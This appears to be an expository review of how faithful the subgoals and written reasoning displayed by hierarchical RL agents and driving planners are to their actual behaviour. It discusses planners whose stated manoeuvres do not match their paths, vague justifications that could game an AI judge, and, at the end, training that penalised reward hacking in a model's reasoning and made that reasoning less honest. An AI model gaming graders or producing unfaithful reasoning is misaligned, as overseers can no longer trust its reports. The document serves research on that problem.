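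Some vagueness will probably remain, because the label can't be more precise than what the worker learned. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a person who believes they left their keycard at home. There may be no deeper fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. Similarly, "hold the key" and "stand where the key is" were the same event throughout training, because the worker picks up the key by stepping onto its square. A room with the key chained to the floor would separate the two, but the worker's behaviour there might be arbitrary.

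### Rival accounts of the same network

Examining a network's internal workings can also leave several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to check every part. They found 85 sub-networks that could each do the computation alone. Each sub-network had, on average, about 536 consistent accounts of what its units were computing. They also tested two different algorithms by intervention, and both matched the network perfectly. Larger networks had far more explanations. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but going beyond four tasks made little further difference.

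*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds signs that the problem extends beyond toy networks to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The different sub-networks in those models did the same job, so the same label might fit whichever one is chosen. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative sub-networks are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

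Interventions are also less decisive if researchers can translate the network's activity into the terms of their explanation in any way they choose. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they got a perfect score on the intervention test with untrained language models. As training progressed, simpler translations were enough. This suggests that success with a simple translation is better evidence, which supports keeping probes simple.

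An explicit manager avoids part of this difficulty because nobody has to interpret any activity to find KEY, but it is still uncertain how to describe it.

### Whether prediction and control are enough

A practical researcher may reply that none of this matters if "get the key" predicts what the worker does and swapping KEY for DOOR changes that behavior as expected. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and cite a dispute in which critics objected that a method's interventions might be activating normally dormant pathways. Researchers defended the method partly by arguing that its explanations were still useful for prediction and control.

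In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a related view of belief, which he calls interpretationism. On this view, asking whether someone has a certain belief is more like asking whether they have style than whether they have a virus, and the answer partly depends on what the questioner is interested in. Dennett's own "intentional stance" is a strategy of predicting a complex system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that interpretationists like Dennett avoid counting thermometers as believers by requiring that the intentional stance explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

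The practical reply is right about labels that would make the same predictions under every change anyone might make, but experimenters test only some changes. "Go left" predicted every move in the original room, but it misled the viewer about any agent that was seeking the key. A viewer needs to know the range of situations in which a label has succeeded at prediction and control. The critics' worry about dormant pathways also stands. Being able to steer an agent with a quantity, as in the edits to the Sokoban agent, doesn't show that the agent ordinarily relies on that quantity.

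Labels that fit the current worker equally well can also lead to different predictions about a better one. If the worker was trying to get the key, a more capable version with the same aim will get it faster, but if it was trying to avoid the key and was just bad at this, the more capable version will stay away. Armstrong and Mindermann worry about this kind of case, in which a machine infers what someone wants from flawed behaviour and then pursues it competently. Chalmers says that a description in terms of algorithms may predict everything a system does without explaining to people why it did it. He also accepts that several explanations of the same action can be useful for different purposes, which seems right for subgoals as well.

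### How much a label can leave out

Even a correct label may cover only part of a subgoal. Director's manager, for example, chooses among 8⁸ possible codes. Specifying one of them takes

log₂ 8⁸ = 24 bits

If a person sorts the decoded pictures under 20 labels, such as "purple wall" or "cave", each label conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. If the codes were divided equally among the labels, each label would cover about 840,000 codes.

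The labels may leave fewer than 19.7 bits of Director's choice unexplained, because a code carries 24 bits only if the manager uses all the codes equally often. Hafner and colleagues train the goal encoder to spread its codes evenly, but the manager chooses whichever codes bring reward. If it used only 100 of them, equally often, a code would carry 6.6 bits, and 20 equally common labels would leave 2.3 bits unexplained. Some codes may also decode to almost the same goal, or to goals that differ only in ways the worker ignores, such as the texture of the wall behind a balloon.

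The more relevant quantity is how much the code would tell someone about the worker's next actions if they already knew the state s and the label:

I(code; actions | s, label)

This can be far below 24 bits. In a game with four possible moves, for example, the eight moves that follow a code can carry at most 8 × log₂ 4 = 16 bits. To test whether the omitted part matters, an experimenter could keep the state the same and swap one "purple wall" code for another. If the worker does the same thing each time, the label has left out little that affects its behaviour. The number of bits doesn't measure importance, however, because a single bit can determine whether the worker stops at a wall or runs into it.

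### Information that leaks through named concepts

A similar problem arises in concept bottleneck models, which score an input on concepts that people have named and then use the scores to predict an answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that has to decide whether the person in a photograph is male. Its score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps it answer. A reader would assume the score measures age.

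This is called leakage in the field, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it and Y is the answer. The score tells the rest of the model more about the answer than the concept itself does.

A graded score can carry information that its label doesn't mention. Suppose a manager has to send a worker a score between 0 and 1 for "needs the key". It could send 0.8 when the key is on the left and 0.9 when it is on the right. A person would read both as "yes", but the worker could use the difference to choose a direction. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes such leakage to graded scores. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), yes-or-no concepts reduce leakage but don't eliminate it.

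Training both parts of the model together encourages leakage, much as it encourages a manager and worker to develop private meanings. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes research in which leakage occurred even though the concepts were statistically unrelated to each other. One suggested cause is that the list of concepts is too small for the information the model needs to pass on. The survey also describes a proposed remedy, a side channel that lets the model use the image directly, but in an agent with subgoals such a channel would bypass the subgoal.

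A low leakage score can therefore be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on how much extra information their concept scores carry about the answer:

| Design | Extra information about the answer |
|---|---|
| CBM (the basic design) | 0.052 |
| CEM | 0.098 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 |
| ECBM | 0.002 |

ECBM scores almost zero on leakage because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A worker that ignores its subgoals would score equally well, so a leakage test is informative only after a test of whether the subgoals control the worker's decisions.

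*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing a model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80 percent and the model gets 86, at least 6 points must have come from other information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains models after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about the answer. A model that still predicts well must be passing the answer through its concept scores in some other way. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one, while an existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly.

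*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage also makes it harder for people to intervene. Someone who corrects the score for "young" may erase information about the basketball team too, so even an accurate correction may make the model's answer wrong.

In reinforcement learning, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) used this effect as a test. Its agents estimated named concepts and used those estimates to help choose their actions. At every step, the experimenters replaced the estimates with the true values from the simulation. If the agents had been relying on extra information encoded in the estimates, their reward should have fallen sharply, but it fell only slightly. The estimates evidently carried little extra information that the agents needed, provided that the agents were using them at all.

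Most subgoals have no true value to substitute, so for Director an experimenter could instead replace each code with a typical code that has the same label. If the agent still finished its tasks about as well as before, the labels would capture most of what the worker needs from its goals.

### Writing a careful label

A subgoal label is more useful if it includes the situations in which experimenters tested it and the rival descriptions those tests ruled out. For the CoinRun agent, it might read: "The agent moves right, and the coin sometimes influences it. Tests with coins in random positions and an end wall it could pass through ruled out 'go to the coin' and 'stop at the wall' as full descriptions." The label should also identify the trained agent, since training with another random seed may produce different preferences.

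A careful label for KEY might be "The agent goes to the key and picks it up. This was tested on one agent, in rooms of 7 to 20 squares, with a yellow or blue key on the left or right and a yellow cup as a decoy. The tests rule out 'go left' and 'reach the yellow thing'." The tests wouldn't rule out "reach the nearest key", because every room had only one key. Someone planning to use the agent in a room with two keys would know to test that first.

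## What a displayed subgoal tells its viewer and what it leaves out

Once KEY has an accurate label, a viewer can use it to predict what the agent will do next and to explain why. A subgoal may do only one of these well. If the worker ignores its subgoal and goes left whenever it lacks the key, KEY predicts every step without explaining any of them. If the worker obeys but the manager switches subgoals several times a second, the current subgoal explains the current step but doesn't reliably predict where the agent will be in five seconds.

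### What studies with people can measure

Researchers can ask people to predict an agent's next move, score how well people and the agent work together, or ask people how much they trust the agent and which explanation they prefer. These measures matter for designing a display, but they don't show that a subgoal is faithful. In the seven-square room, viewers see the same subgoals and moves whether the worker follows its subgoal or ignores it, so their predictions, trust and preferences can't reveal which worker they watched.

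Subgoals can help people even when they falsely explain a decision. Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, had 105 people run a simulated restaurant kitchen, most of them with advice from a planning program. Some of those advised saw only a recommended action, such as "Chop the tomato". Others also saw which meal the action was for, but a separate search had worked that out after the planner chose the action. For some participants, about 15 percent of the recommendations were deliberately bad. People who saw the meals avoided more of these, though the difference was significant in only one of the two games. In a final game without advice, they also delivered meals with less delay than people who had seen only the faulty adviser's recommended actions.

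The researchers made a bad recommendation by replacing the right action with a random one that some later meal would need. Naming the meal probably helped because people could see it was the wrong one to be working on. But the program had recommended that action because of a random draw, not because of the stated meal.

### An agent that announced its subtasks

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, showed people the choices of a manager trained by reinforcement learning. They used the game Overcooked-AI, with a person and an agent sharing a kitchen and scoring points by serving soup. The manager picked one of twelve subtasks, and its choice determined which worker policy moved the agent. A program turned the same choice into a sentence for the human teammate, such as "I want to put onion in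 pot", an example from the paper's shorter conference version. The message therefore came from the choice that directed the worker, unlike the meals in the restaurant study.

The manager chose a subtask at every time step, ten times a second, and often switched subtasks while the agent was working steadily. In a pilot with eight students, displaying every choice proved overwhelming. The final system sent messages only at certain moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way or the manager had switched subtasks, and waited at least six seconds between them. In an 80-second game, the manager made about 800 choices and the person received at most 14 messages.

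The analysis covered 38 people, most of them experienced gamers, who each played four games. Of these, 14 played without messages, 14 could read messages at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard them in a synthetic voice.

| | No messages | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per game, in points | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

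Only the difference in felt bond was statistically significant, with the speech group scoring lower than the other two. The study was too small to detect medium-sized effects, so it doesn't show that the messages were useless to players. The bond result is also uncertain, because it rests on ten people who heard voices of varying quality, and the conference version reported no significant differences on the questionnaires.

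Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a spoken intention sounds like a commitment, which this manager couldn't keep. Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until late, but one who had been reading them complained that the agent would announce one thing and then do another.

A message can be faithful despite such a mismatch. If the manager picks "put onion in pot" and switches to "pick up dish" half a second later, the first message correctly explains the five steps before the switch but is wrong as a prediction of the next five seconds. Fernandes and Sardinha propose a manager that commits to each subtask for longer, which would make the messages better predictions but wouldn't affect whether the worker follows the subtask. The study's evidence that the worker does follow it comes from the agent's design, not from the players.

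### Ratings by readers

Ratings of an explanation can rise for reasons unrelated to the agent. An early example is HEX-RL, an agent built to play text adventures such as *Zork* and described in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2022). The agent stored facts about the game world and explained an action by listing the facts its network had weighted most heavily, such as "egg is interactable". A later analysis of whole games produced longer explanations that linked an action to a step it made possible, such as taking the egg in order to open it.

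Forty people compared the lists of facts with explanations built from words in the game's text. They preferred the facts when asked which explanation made them more confident in the agent's choice, which seemed more human, and which helped them understand the choice. In a separate test, people rated the longer explanations about as highly as the lists on most questions, and significantly higher for making sense of the agent's actions in light of its goal.

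Peng and colleagues used several filters to decide which later steps to mention, including a language model trained on transcripts of people playing. Adding this filter significantly improved people's ratings for confidence and understanding. But the filter had no access to the agent's network and favoured steps that a human player would be likely to take. The improvement therefore shows that the explanations became more plausible, meaning closer to what people expect. The three ratings were also correlated (0.89 between "human" and "understandable" in the first comparison), so people may mostly have been reporting one overall impression.

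*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes a similar problem with written summaries of an agent's whole policy. People strongly preferred these summaries to demonstrations of the agent's behaviour, but the more abstract and fluent summaries become, the harder it is to tell whether they are faithful.

### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

A stricter test is to derive what an explanation implies and check it against the agent. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) did this with three agents that play Crafter, the survival game Director also played. The agents' rewards led one to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. None of the agents has a manager, so any subgoal in an explanation is a hypothesis about a single network.

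In each of 41 scenarios, a language model answers a question about one agent in one situation, such as why it is making a pickaxe instead of a sword. An evaluator, also a language model, reads the answer and derives five predictions about what the agent would do if the situation changed. The researchers then make each change, run the agent and count the correct predictions.

| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions (%) | Fluency (0 to 1) |
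|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 17 | 0.99 |
| The same, told to reflect on its draft | 18 | 0.96 |
| The same, with each doubtful claim tested on the agent | 46 | 0.97 |

The language model without tools wrote almost flawless prose but was nearly always wrong about the agent. Reflecting on its draft made no real difference, but splitting the draft into claims and testing them helped. For example, if a draft said that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the model could remove the iron and see whether the agent still made the pickaxe. This took about 2.6 times as much text processing as drafting without tests.

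The 46 percent score isn't the share of statements that are true. The tests for each explanation come from the explanation itself, so they may be easier for one that makes a few simple claims than for one that describes a whole strategy. Kim, Mun and colleagues also haven't checked whether high-scoring explanations help people make better predictions.

Correct predictions are better evidence than high ratings, but they don't show whether a displayed subgoal controls the action. The tests change the agent's situation but never directly change its subgoal, so an explanation could pass them just as easily whether the worker follows its subgoal or ignores it.

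### What a true subgoal omits

A displayed subgoal doesn't tell the viewer what route the agent will take, even if experimenters have swapped the subgoal, checked its label, and established that the agent stepped left to get the key. This mattered in the shared kitchen, where a player who heard that the agent wanted to serve soup couldn't tell which way round the counter it would go. One player told Fernandes and Sardinha that "Get out the way" would have been more useful.

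KEY also looks the same whether the manager gave it a probability of 0.99 or 0.51. Showing the probability of every subgoal would be easy and would let the viewer see when a switch is likely, but not why the manager rejected the other subgoals. Fernandes and Sardinha point out that a manager like theirs keeps no record of why it switched or what alternatives it considered, so the display can't include this information.

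When a manager earns more than one reward, the most serious omission from a displayed subgoal is the reason the manager chose it. Director's manager, for example, earns a bonus for reaching new states as well as the task reward, and one version of HEX-RL earned rewards for both game points and new facts. Taking the egg in *Zork* scores five points and presumably adds a fact, so either reward could be the reason for choosing it.

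Suppose the manager in the seven-square room estimates the task reward T and the novelty reward N that each subgoal will bring, and picks the subgoal with the higher total:

Q(s, g) = T(s, g) + N(s, g)

The table gives its estimates at the start of an episode, early and late in training.

| Stage of training | Subgoal | Task (T) | Novelty (N) | Total (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | KEY | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
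| Early | DOOR | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Late | KEY | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Late | DOOR | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The manager picks KEY both times, by the same margin of 0.20. Early on, when it has never seen the door open, it picks KEY because the agent has rarely held the key. Later, it picks KEY because fetching the key first opens the door on the ninth step instead of the fifteenth. If someone adds an unfamiliar cup to the room and "CUP" to the list of subgoals, the early manager may well choose the cup, while the late one will probably stay with the key. A viewer who has seen only KEY can't tell which choice to expect.

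### Splitting the reward into parts

The table is a small example of reward decomposition, in which an agent keeps a separate value estimate for each part of its reward and acts on the sum. To explain why it chose g over g′, a program lists the difference for each part c:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, g) − Q_c(s, g′)

Early in training, KEY's advantage over DOOR is 0 for the task and 0.20 for novelty. Late in training, it is 0.20 for the task and 0 for novelty.

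The same method can explain how a worker pursues its subgoal. Suppose the room is larger, the key is to the west with a skull in the way, and the worker keeps separate estimates for reaching its subgoal and for avoiding the skull.

| Step | Reaching the key | Avoiding the skull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | −4 | −5 | −9 |
| South | −6 | −1 | −7 |

Stepping south is worse by 2 for reaching the key and better by 4 for avoiding the skull, so the worker steps south. That step would look like a mistake to a viewer who saw only KEY. But the numbers are hard to interpret without KEY, because they depend on where the agent is heading after this step. If its subgoal were a door to the east, the skull would hardly matter. The subgoal and the decomposition are therefore more informative together than alone.

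A value estimate near 0 for the skull could mean that the worker has learned to keep well clear of it, or that it hasn't yet learned that skulls are dangerous. The estimates also depend on how the designers chose to divide the reward into parts, and they explain a choice only if the agent chooses by comparing them. Many managers are networks that output a subgoal directly and use value estimates only in training. For such a manager, the table would show what training had favoured, and an experimenter would still have to add the cup to see what the manager does.

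Sometimes a choice has no single reason. If KEY were ahead by 0.20 on both the task and novelty rewards, removing either reward from the sum would leave the choice unchanged.

### Why this and not that

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?", where the alternative is called the foil. Naming the foil can greatly shorten the answer. In Winikoff's coffee example, the full explanation of why the agent fetched its own staff card had six items. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two remain: it has its own card, and it prefers that one. The desire for kitchen coffee is left out because it would equally explain fetching the colleague's card.

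For agents that plan, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) describes a way to build such answers. A program adds the foil to the planning problem as a constraint, solves the problem again and compares the two plans. In the seven-square room, a viewer might ask why the agent didn't go to the door first. The answer is that doing so would have delayed the reward by six steps. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the same kind of explanation for a car that takes one road because the alternative would have been slower.

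This comparison shows that KEY was the better choice, but not that the manager chose it for that reason. A manager that always emits KEY first would get the same favorable explanation.

People often ask about a style of behaviour rather than a single action. TalkToAgent, Kim and colleagues' system for answering questions about a policy, can simulate what would have happened if the agent had acted more cautiously and compare each part of the expected reward. A related method searches for a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied this method to reinforcement learning only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

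Winikoff also tested contrastive explanations on 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. People given contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people given full ones. Median trust ratings out of 5 were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Both kinds came from the same tree of goals, so the difference in trust can't be because one described the program more faithfully.

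A contrastive explanation can fail if it uses the wrong foil, the alternative it compares the action with. In one scenario, the explanation covered why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation in that scenario, perhaps because they had never expected the robot to toss the pancake.

### Where an explanation can stop

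Every explanation leaves out some of its own reasons, so it may seem unfair to criticise a subgoal for doing so. If KEY needs a reason, so do the value estimate behind it, the training that produced that estimate, and the reward that the designers chose. An explanation that followed this chain to the end would be useless to someone in the middle of cooking.

This is a good defence of an incomplete explanation, but not of a false one. If the worker ignores KEY, then KEY is a false explanation of the step, because it had no effect on it.

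Where an explanation based on a true subgoal should stop depends on the viewer. Winikoff assumes that the action someone asks about is the first one that surprised them, so the explanation can skip the steps before it. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) applies similar reasoning to what the viewer already knows. In its example of a planning agent, a viewer needs an explanation if they don't know that an action depends on a certain condition, but not if they can work out the missing facts themselves.

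An explanation can reasonably stop at the subgoal when no likely answer to the next "why" would change what the viewer does. A cook deciding whether to fetch an onion needs to know that the agent is already fetching one and is likely to finish. The manager may have chosen that subtask for points or for novelty, but the reason makes no difference to the cook over the next few seconds.

A displayed subgoal isn't enough for someone deciding whether to use the agent in a kitchen full of unfamiliar objects, where a manager that seeks novelty might abandon the soup. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* calls questions about one decision local and questions about how a robot decides in general global. This person has a global question, and a log of subgoals from the old kitchen could look the same whether or not the manager seeks novelty. The subgoal isn't enough for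 an engineer investigating a collision either. The engineer learns from "it was going to the dispenser" where the agent was heading, but not whether to change the manager's rewards or the worker's way of getting there.

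## Driving and robot systems that state their next step in words

Some robots and driving systems write down their next step before taking it. They run on vision-language-action models, networks that take in camera images and text and output movements. Such a model might describe the road, give a reason for slowing down, write "yield", and only then plan the car's path. The written manoeuvre serves as a subgoal that anyone can read. But the same network writes the manoeuvre and plans the path, and it still has the camera images when it plans, so it may plan the same path whatever it has written.

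Foutter and colleagues trained a planner of this kind for driving. From a forward camera image and a short instruction, it writes two or three sentences about the scene and two or three more that justify what it will do. It then picks one speed manoeuvre (such as "follow lead vehicle") and one steering manoeuvre (such as "lane keeping") from fixed lists. Finally, it outputs 24 points for the car to pass through at quarter-second intervals over the next six seconds. The points are closer together when the car is meant to slow down.

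The planner learned to write justifications from examples written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each recorded drive, Gemini received the camera image, usually with the car's actual path drawn on it, and a chart of the car's speed. Its instructions were to explain the driving as a response to the scene, without mentioning the path or the chart. The examples are after-the-fact explanations by a model that had seen what the driver did next. One advantage is that the text can include information about the path that isn't in the image, such as whether the driver overtook a slow van, so using the text can improve the planner's path predictions during training.

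### Better paths without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues first examined Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA. On 200 recorded scenes, they compared a version trained only to imitate examples with one also trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version planned the more accurate path, both sideways and along the road.

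Reinforcement learning improved sideways accuracy most reliably where the annotator preferred the newer text. But it also improved sideways accuracy where neither text fitted the scene, and even where the annotator preferred the older text. When the two texts were similar, accuracy along the road improved about as much whether or not they fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which seems right, since splitting 200 scenes among six categories can leave few in some of them.

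Even a larger sample wouldn't show that the model ignored its text, because a driving model can plan a better lane change after writing the same words as before. Similarly, a worker can get better at reaching the key while its manager keeps outputting the same subgoal, KEY.

### Five checks and an automatic judge

Foutter and colleagues tested their own planner with the behavioural test of consistency, in which a record fails if it contains a single mismatch. Gemini judged five pairs of items in each record, and four people also marked 100 records to check its reliability. The researchers also trained a much smaller model, the critic, to reproduce Gemini's marks, because they needed a fast judge during reinforcement learning. The table shows how often Gemini matched the majority of the people, excluding ties, and how accurately the critic reproduced Gemini's marks.

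| Check | Gemini matched people (%) | Critic matched Gemini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scene description fits the image | 87 | 81 |
| Justification fits the scene | 87 | 78 |
| Manoeuvre fits the justification | 95 | 94 |
| Path fits the manoeuvre | 88 | 88 |
| Path fits the justification | 88 | 90 |

On four of the five checks, Gemini's marks agreed with individual people's marks about as well as people's marks agreed with each other. On the second check, they agreed less well. A verdict that a record passed all five checks is less certain than any single mark, because an error on any check can make it wrong. If Gemini's disagreements with the majority were independent across checks, all five of its marks would match the majority in only about 56 percent of records. The disagreements probably cluster in the same records, which would make the true figure higher.

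The paper presents the second check as a comparison between the written scene description and the justification, but Gemini, the judge, was instructed to ignore the description and compare the justification with the camera image. Its marks therefore don't test whether the planner's description is related to what follows. Gemini was also instructed to pass a justification that is too vague to contradict the path. "The car proceeds with care" would pass whether the car sped up or slowed down, so a planner could raise its score by producing vaguer justifications.

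### Training the planner to pass the checks

During reinforcement learning, the critic gave each check a probability P of passing, and the planner's reward was

r = −(path error) + Σ log P + (format score)

The path error is the average distance between the planned points and the points the car actually passed through. The format score penalises badly structured output. The sum covers the five checks, and because it uses the logarithm of each probability, one poor fit lowers it sharply. If every check has a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53, but if one drops to 0.01, the sum is −5.03.

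The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on American scenes. "Reference" means a reward for resembling the recorded path and Gemini's text for it, with another model scoring the resemblance. Except in the last row, the figures are the percentage of records that passed.

| Check | Imitation only | Path error | Reference | Path error and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
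| Scene description fits the image | 48.0 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Justification fits the scene | 68.5 | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Manoeuvre fits the justification | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Path fits the manoeuvre | 60.1 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Path fits the justification | 43.2 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| All five | 27.7 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| Average path error (metres) | 6.12 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

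Before reinforcement learning, the planner's stated manoeuvre matched its justification in 95.1 percent of cases, but its path matched the justification in only 43.2 percent. A passenger reading the text would have found a coherent account that often didn't match the driving.

Training on path error alone raised the share of fully consistent records from 27.7 to 43.4 percent, although that reward didn't measure whether the text fitted the path. One likely reason is that the paths came closer to sensible driving, which the text usually describes, so the two agreed more often. Some of the critic's further gain, to 61.4 percent, could have the same cause, so it doesn't show that the stated manoeuvre came to control the path.

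Training with the critic raised the path error by only 3.7 percent compared with training on path error alone. The critic's lead over the reference reward was small, at 3.9 points in Germany and 2.4 on American scenes. The planner trained with the critic did better on the two checks that involve the path and worse on the two that involve the image, where the critic itself was least accurate.

Gemini supplied the marks that the critic learned from and also graded the finished planners. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect a planner that had adapted to how Gemini grades. Testing on 20,000 scenes doesn't remove this bias, and the human marks can't rule it out because they covered records from before this training.

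The tests were also open-loop, meaning that each planner proposed a path for a recorded scene and no car drove it. In real traffic, a small error changes what the camera sees next, and the planner then has to write a new manoeuvre. Foutter and colleagues say an important next step is testing in a simulator that responds to the planner.

### Inserting a cyclist

Foutter and colleagues also had Gemini add a hazard to each of 66 German images, such as a fire on the road, a car on the wrong side or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each planner's output before and after the change. It judged whether the text identified the hazard and stated a suitable response, whether the path changed in a sensible direction, and whether the text and path suited the hazard and matched each other.

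| Planner | Text responded (%) | Path responded (%) | Text and path fitted together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path error and critic | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Path error | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Reference | 9.1 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

In one scene with an added cyclist, the planner trained only on path error wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. The planner trained with the critic wrote that it would slow down and then slowed down.

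Foutter and colleagues report that this planner did 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo on the joint score, but that is five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. The planners also hadn't trained on AI-generated images, and the researchers treat the results as a rough indication.

The planner trained with the critic changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes, but its text met the standard in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the path responded to the hazard without the text properly accounting for it. The text may have contributed in some of these, for example by changing to "yield" with a vague reason. But a gap like this would be expected if information about the hazard reached the path directly from the image.

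These tests can't show whether such a bypass exists, because painting in a cyclist changes the image the planner receives. To find out, an experimenter would have to keep the image unchanged and overwrite the written manoeuvre.

### Swapping the text during training

One of the rewards that Foutter and colleagues tried for comparison came close to this. They replaced the planner's reasoning with reasoning from other scenes that implied a different manoeuvre, then measured how probable the planner's original path was. The reward was higher if the path was more probable after the planner's own reasoning than after the replacement. With this reward, 43.9 percent of records passed all five checks, hardly more than with training on path error alone.

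That figure doesn't show that the reward failed, because after semantic drift the path could depend heavily on the words and still fail the checks. The swap would test this planner better, provided the experimenter also looked at where the new path went.

A second reward, which compared the planner's path with and without its text, left only 25.0 percent of records fully consistent. It had the form

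r = tanh(10 · [log p(path | image, text) − log p(path | image)])

where tanh is a function that levels off at 1. The factor of 10 makes it level off early. A path that is only 35 percent more probable with the text than without it already earns 99.5 percent of the maximum, so the planner had almost no reason to depend on its text more than slightly.

Changing the text gave little control over what the robot did in the tests on DeepThinkVLA and on the policies that Fang and colleagues studied. Foutter and colleagues mention a method that checks proposed actions against the robot's written plan while the robot is running and discards any that don't fit. Changing the plan would change which actions are kept, so the plan would have some control over the robot even if it had no effect on the network proposing the actions.

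### Cutting the reasoning short

*Why2Speak* tests whether a model's decisions depend on its written reasoning in a simpler setting. The language model Qwen3-8B follows a conversation among several people and, at each point, either speaks or stays silent. Speaking is right at about 13 percent of the points. The model can write out its reasoning first or decide immediately.

Without written reasoning, the model spoke at 98.9 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, this fell to 23.2 percent, but the model missed 57.9 percent of the moments when it should have spoken. Training the model to decide directly improved its decisions overall (a macro-F1 of 0.620, compared with 0.536 for the original model with reasoning), but the trained model wrote no reasons for them. Making it reason anyway lowered its score to 0.367. Requiring a model to explain its decisions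 can therefore change them.

Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7 percent of the decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 percent. Disturbing the reasoning tended to push the model back towards speaking, whatever the missing words had been, so the 27.7 percent alone doesn't show that the decisions depended heavily on the second half. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is a better measure of what the content of the first half contributed. The effect is modest but too large to be chance.

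The researchers also used probes to find out when the model reached its decision. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a case where the model spoke above one where it stayed silent, so guessing would score 0.5. Before the reasoning began, the score was 0.66, about the same as the 0.63 for a classifier given only the words of the conversation. It was at most 0.68 three quarters of the way through, then rose to 0.98 at the end. This suggests the model formed its decision late in the reasoning instead of deciding first and justifying it afterwards. But on longer, more realistic conversations, the researchers found some trace of the decision before the reasoning began.

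Probe results were less clear for the model's reasons. The researchers sorted reasons for speaking into five types, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, and looked at 89 cases where the model's stated reason differed from the dataset's. Before the model reasoned, the probe's prediction matched the stated reason in 25.8 percent of these cases and the dataset's reason in 34.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. After the model reasoned, the prediction matched the stated reason in 40.4 percent and the dataset's in 20.2 percent.

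By then the model's internal activity also reflected the text it had just written. The probe may have picked up that text, so its result doesn't show that the stated reason was the real one. The same objection would apply to a probe that finds "yield" in a driving planner after the planner has written "yield". The five types were also hard to apply, since two people who sorted 120 of the texts agreed on only 38 percent of them.

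### Penalising what a model writes

Training can also make written reasoning less honest if the reward depends on what the reasoning contains. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

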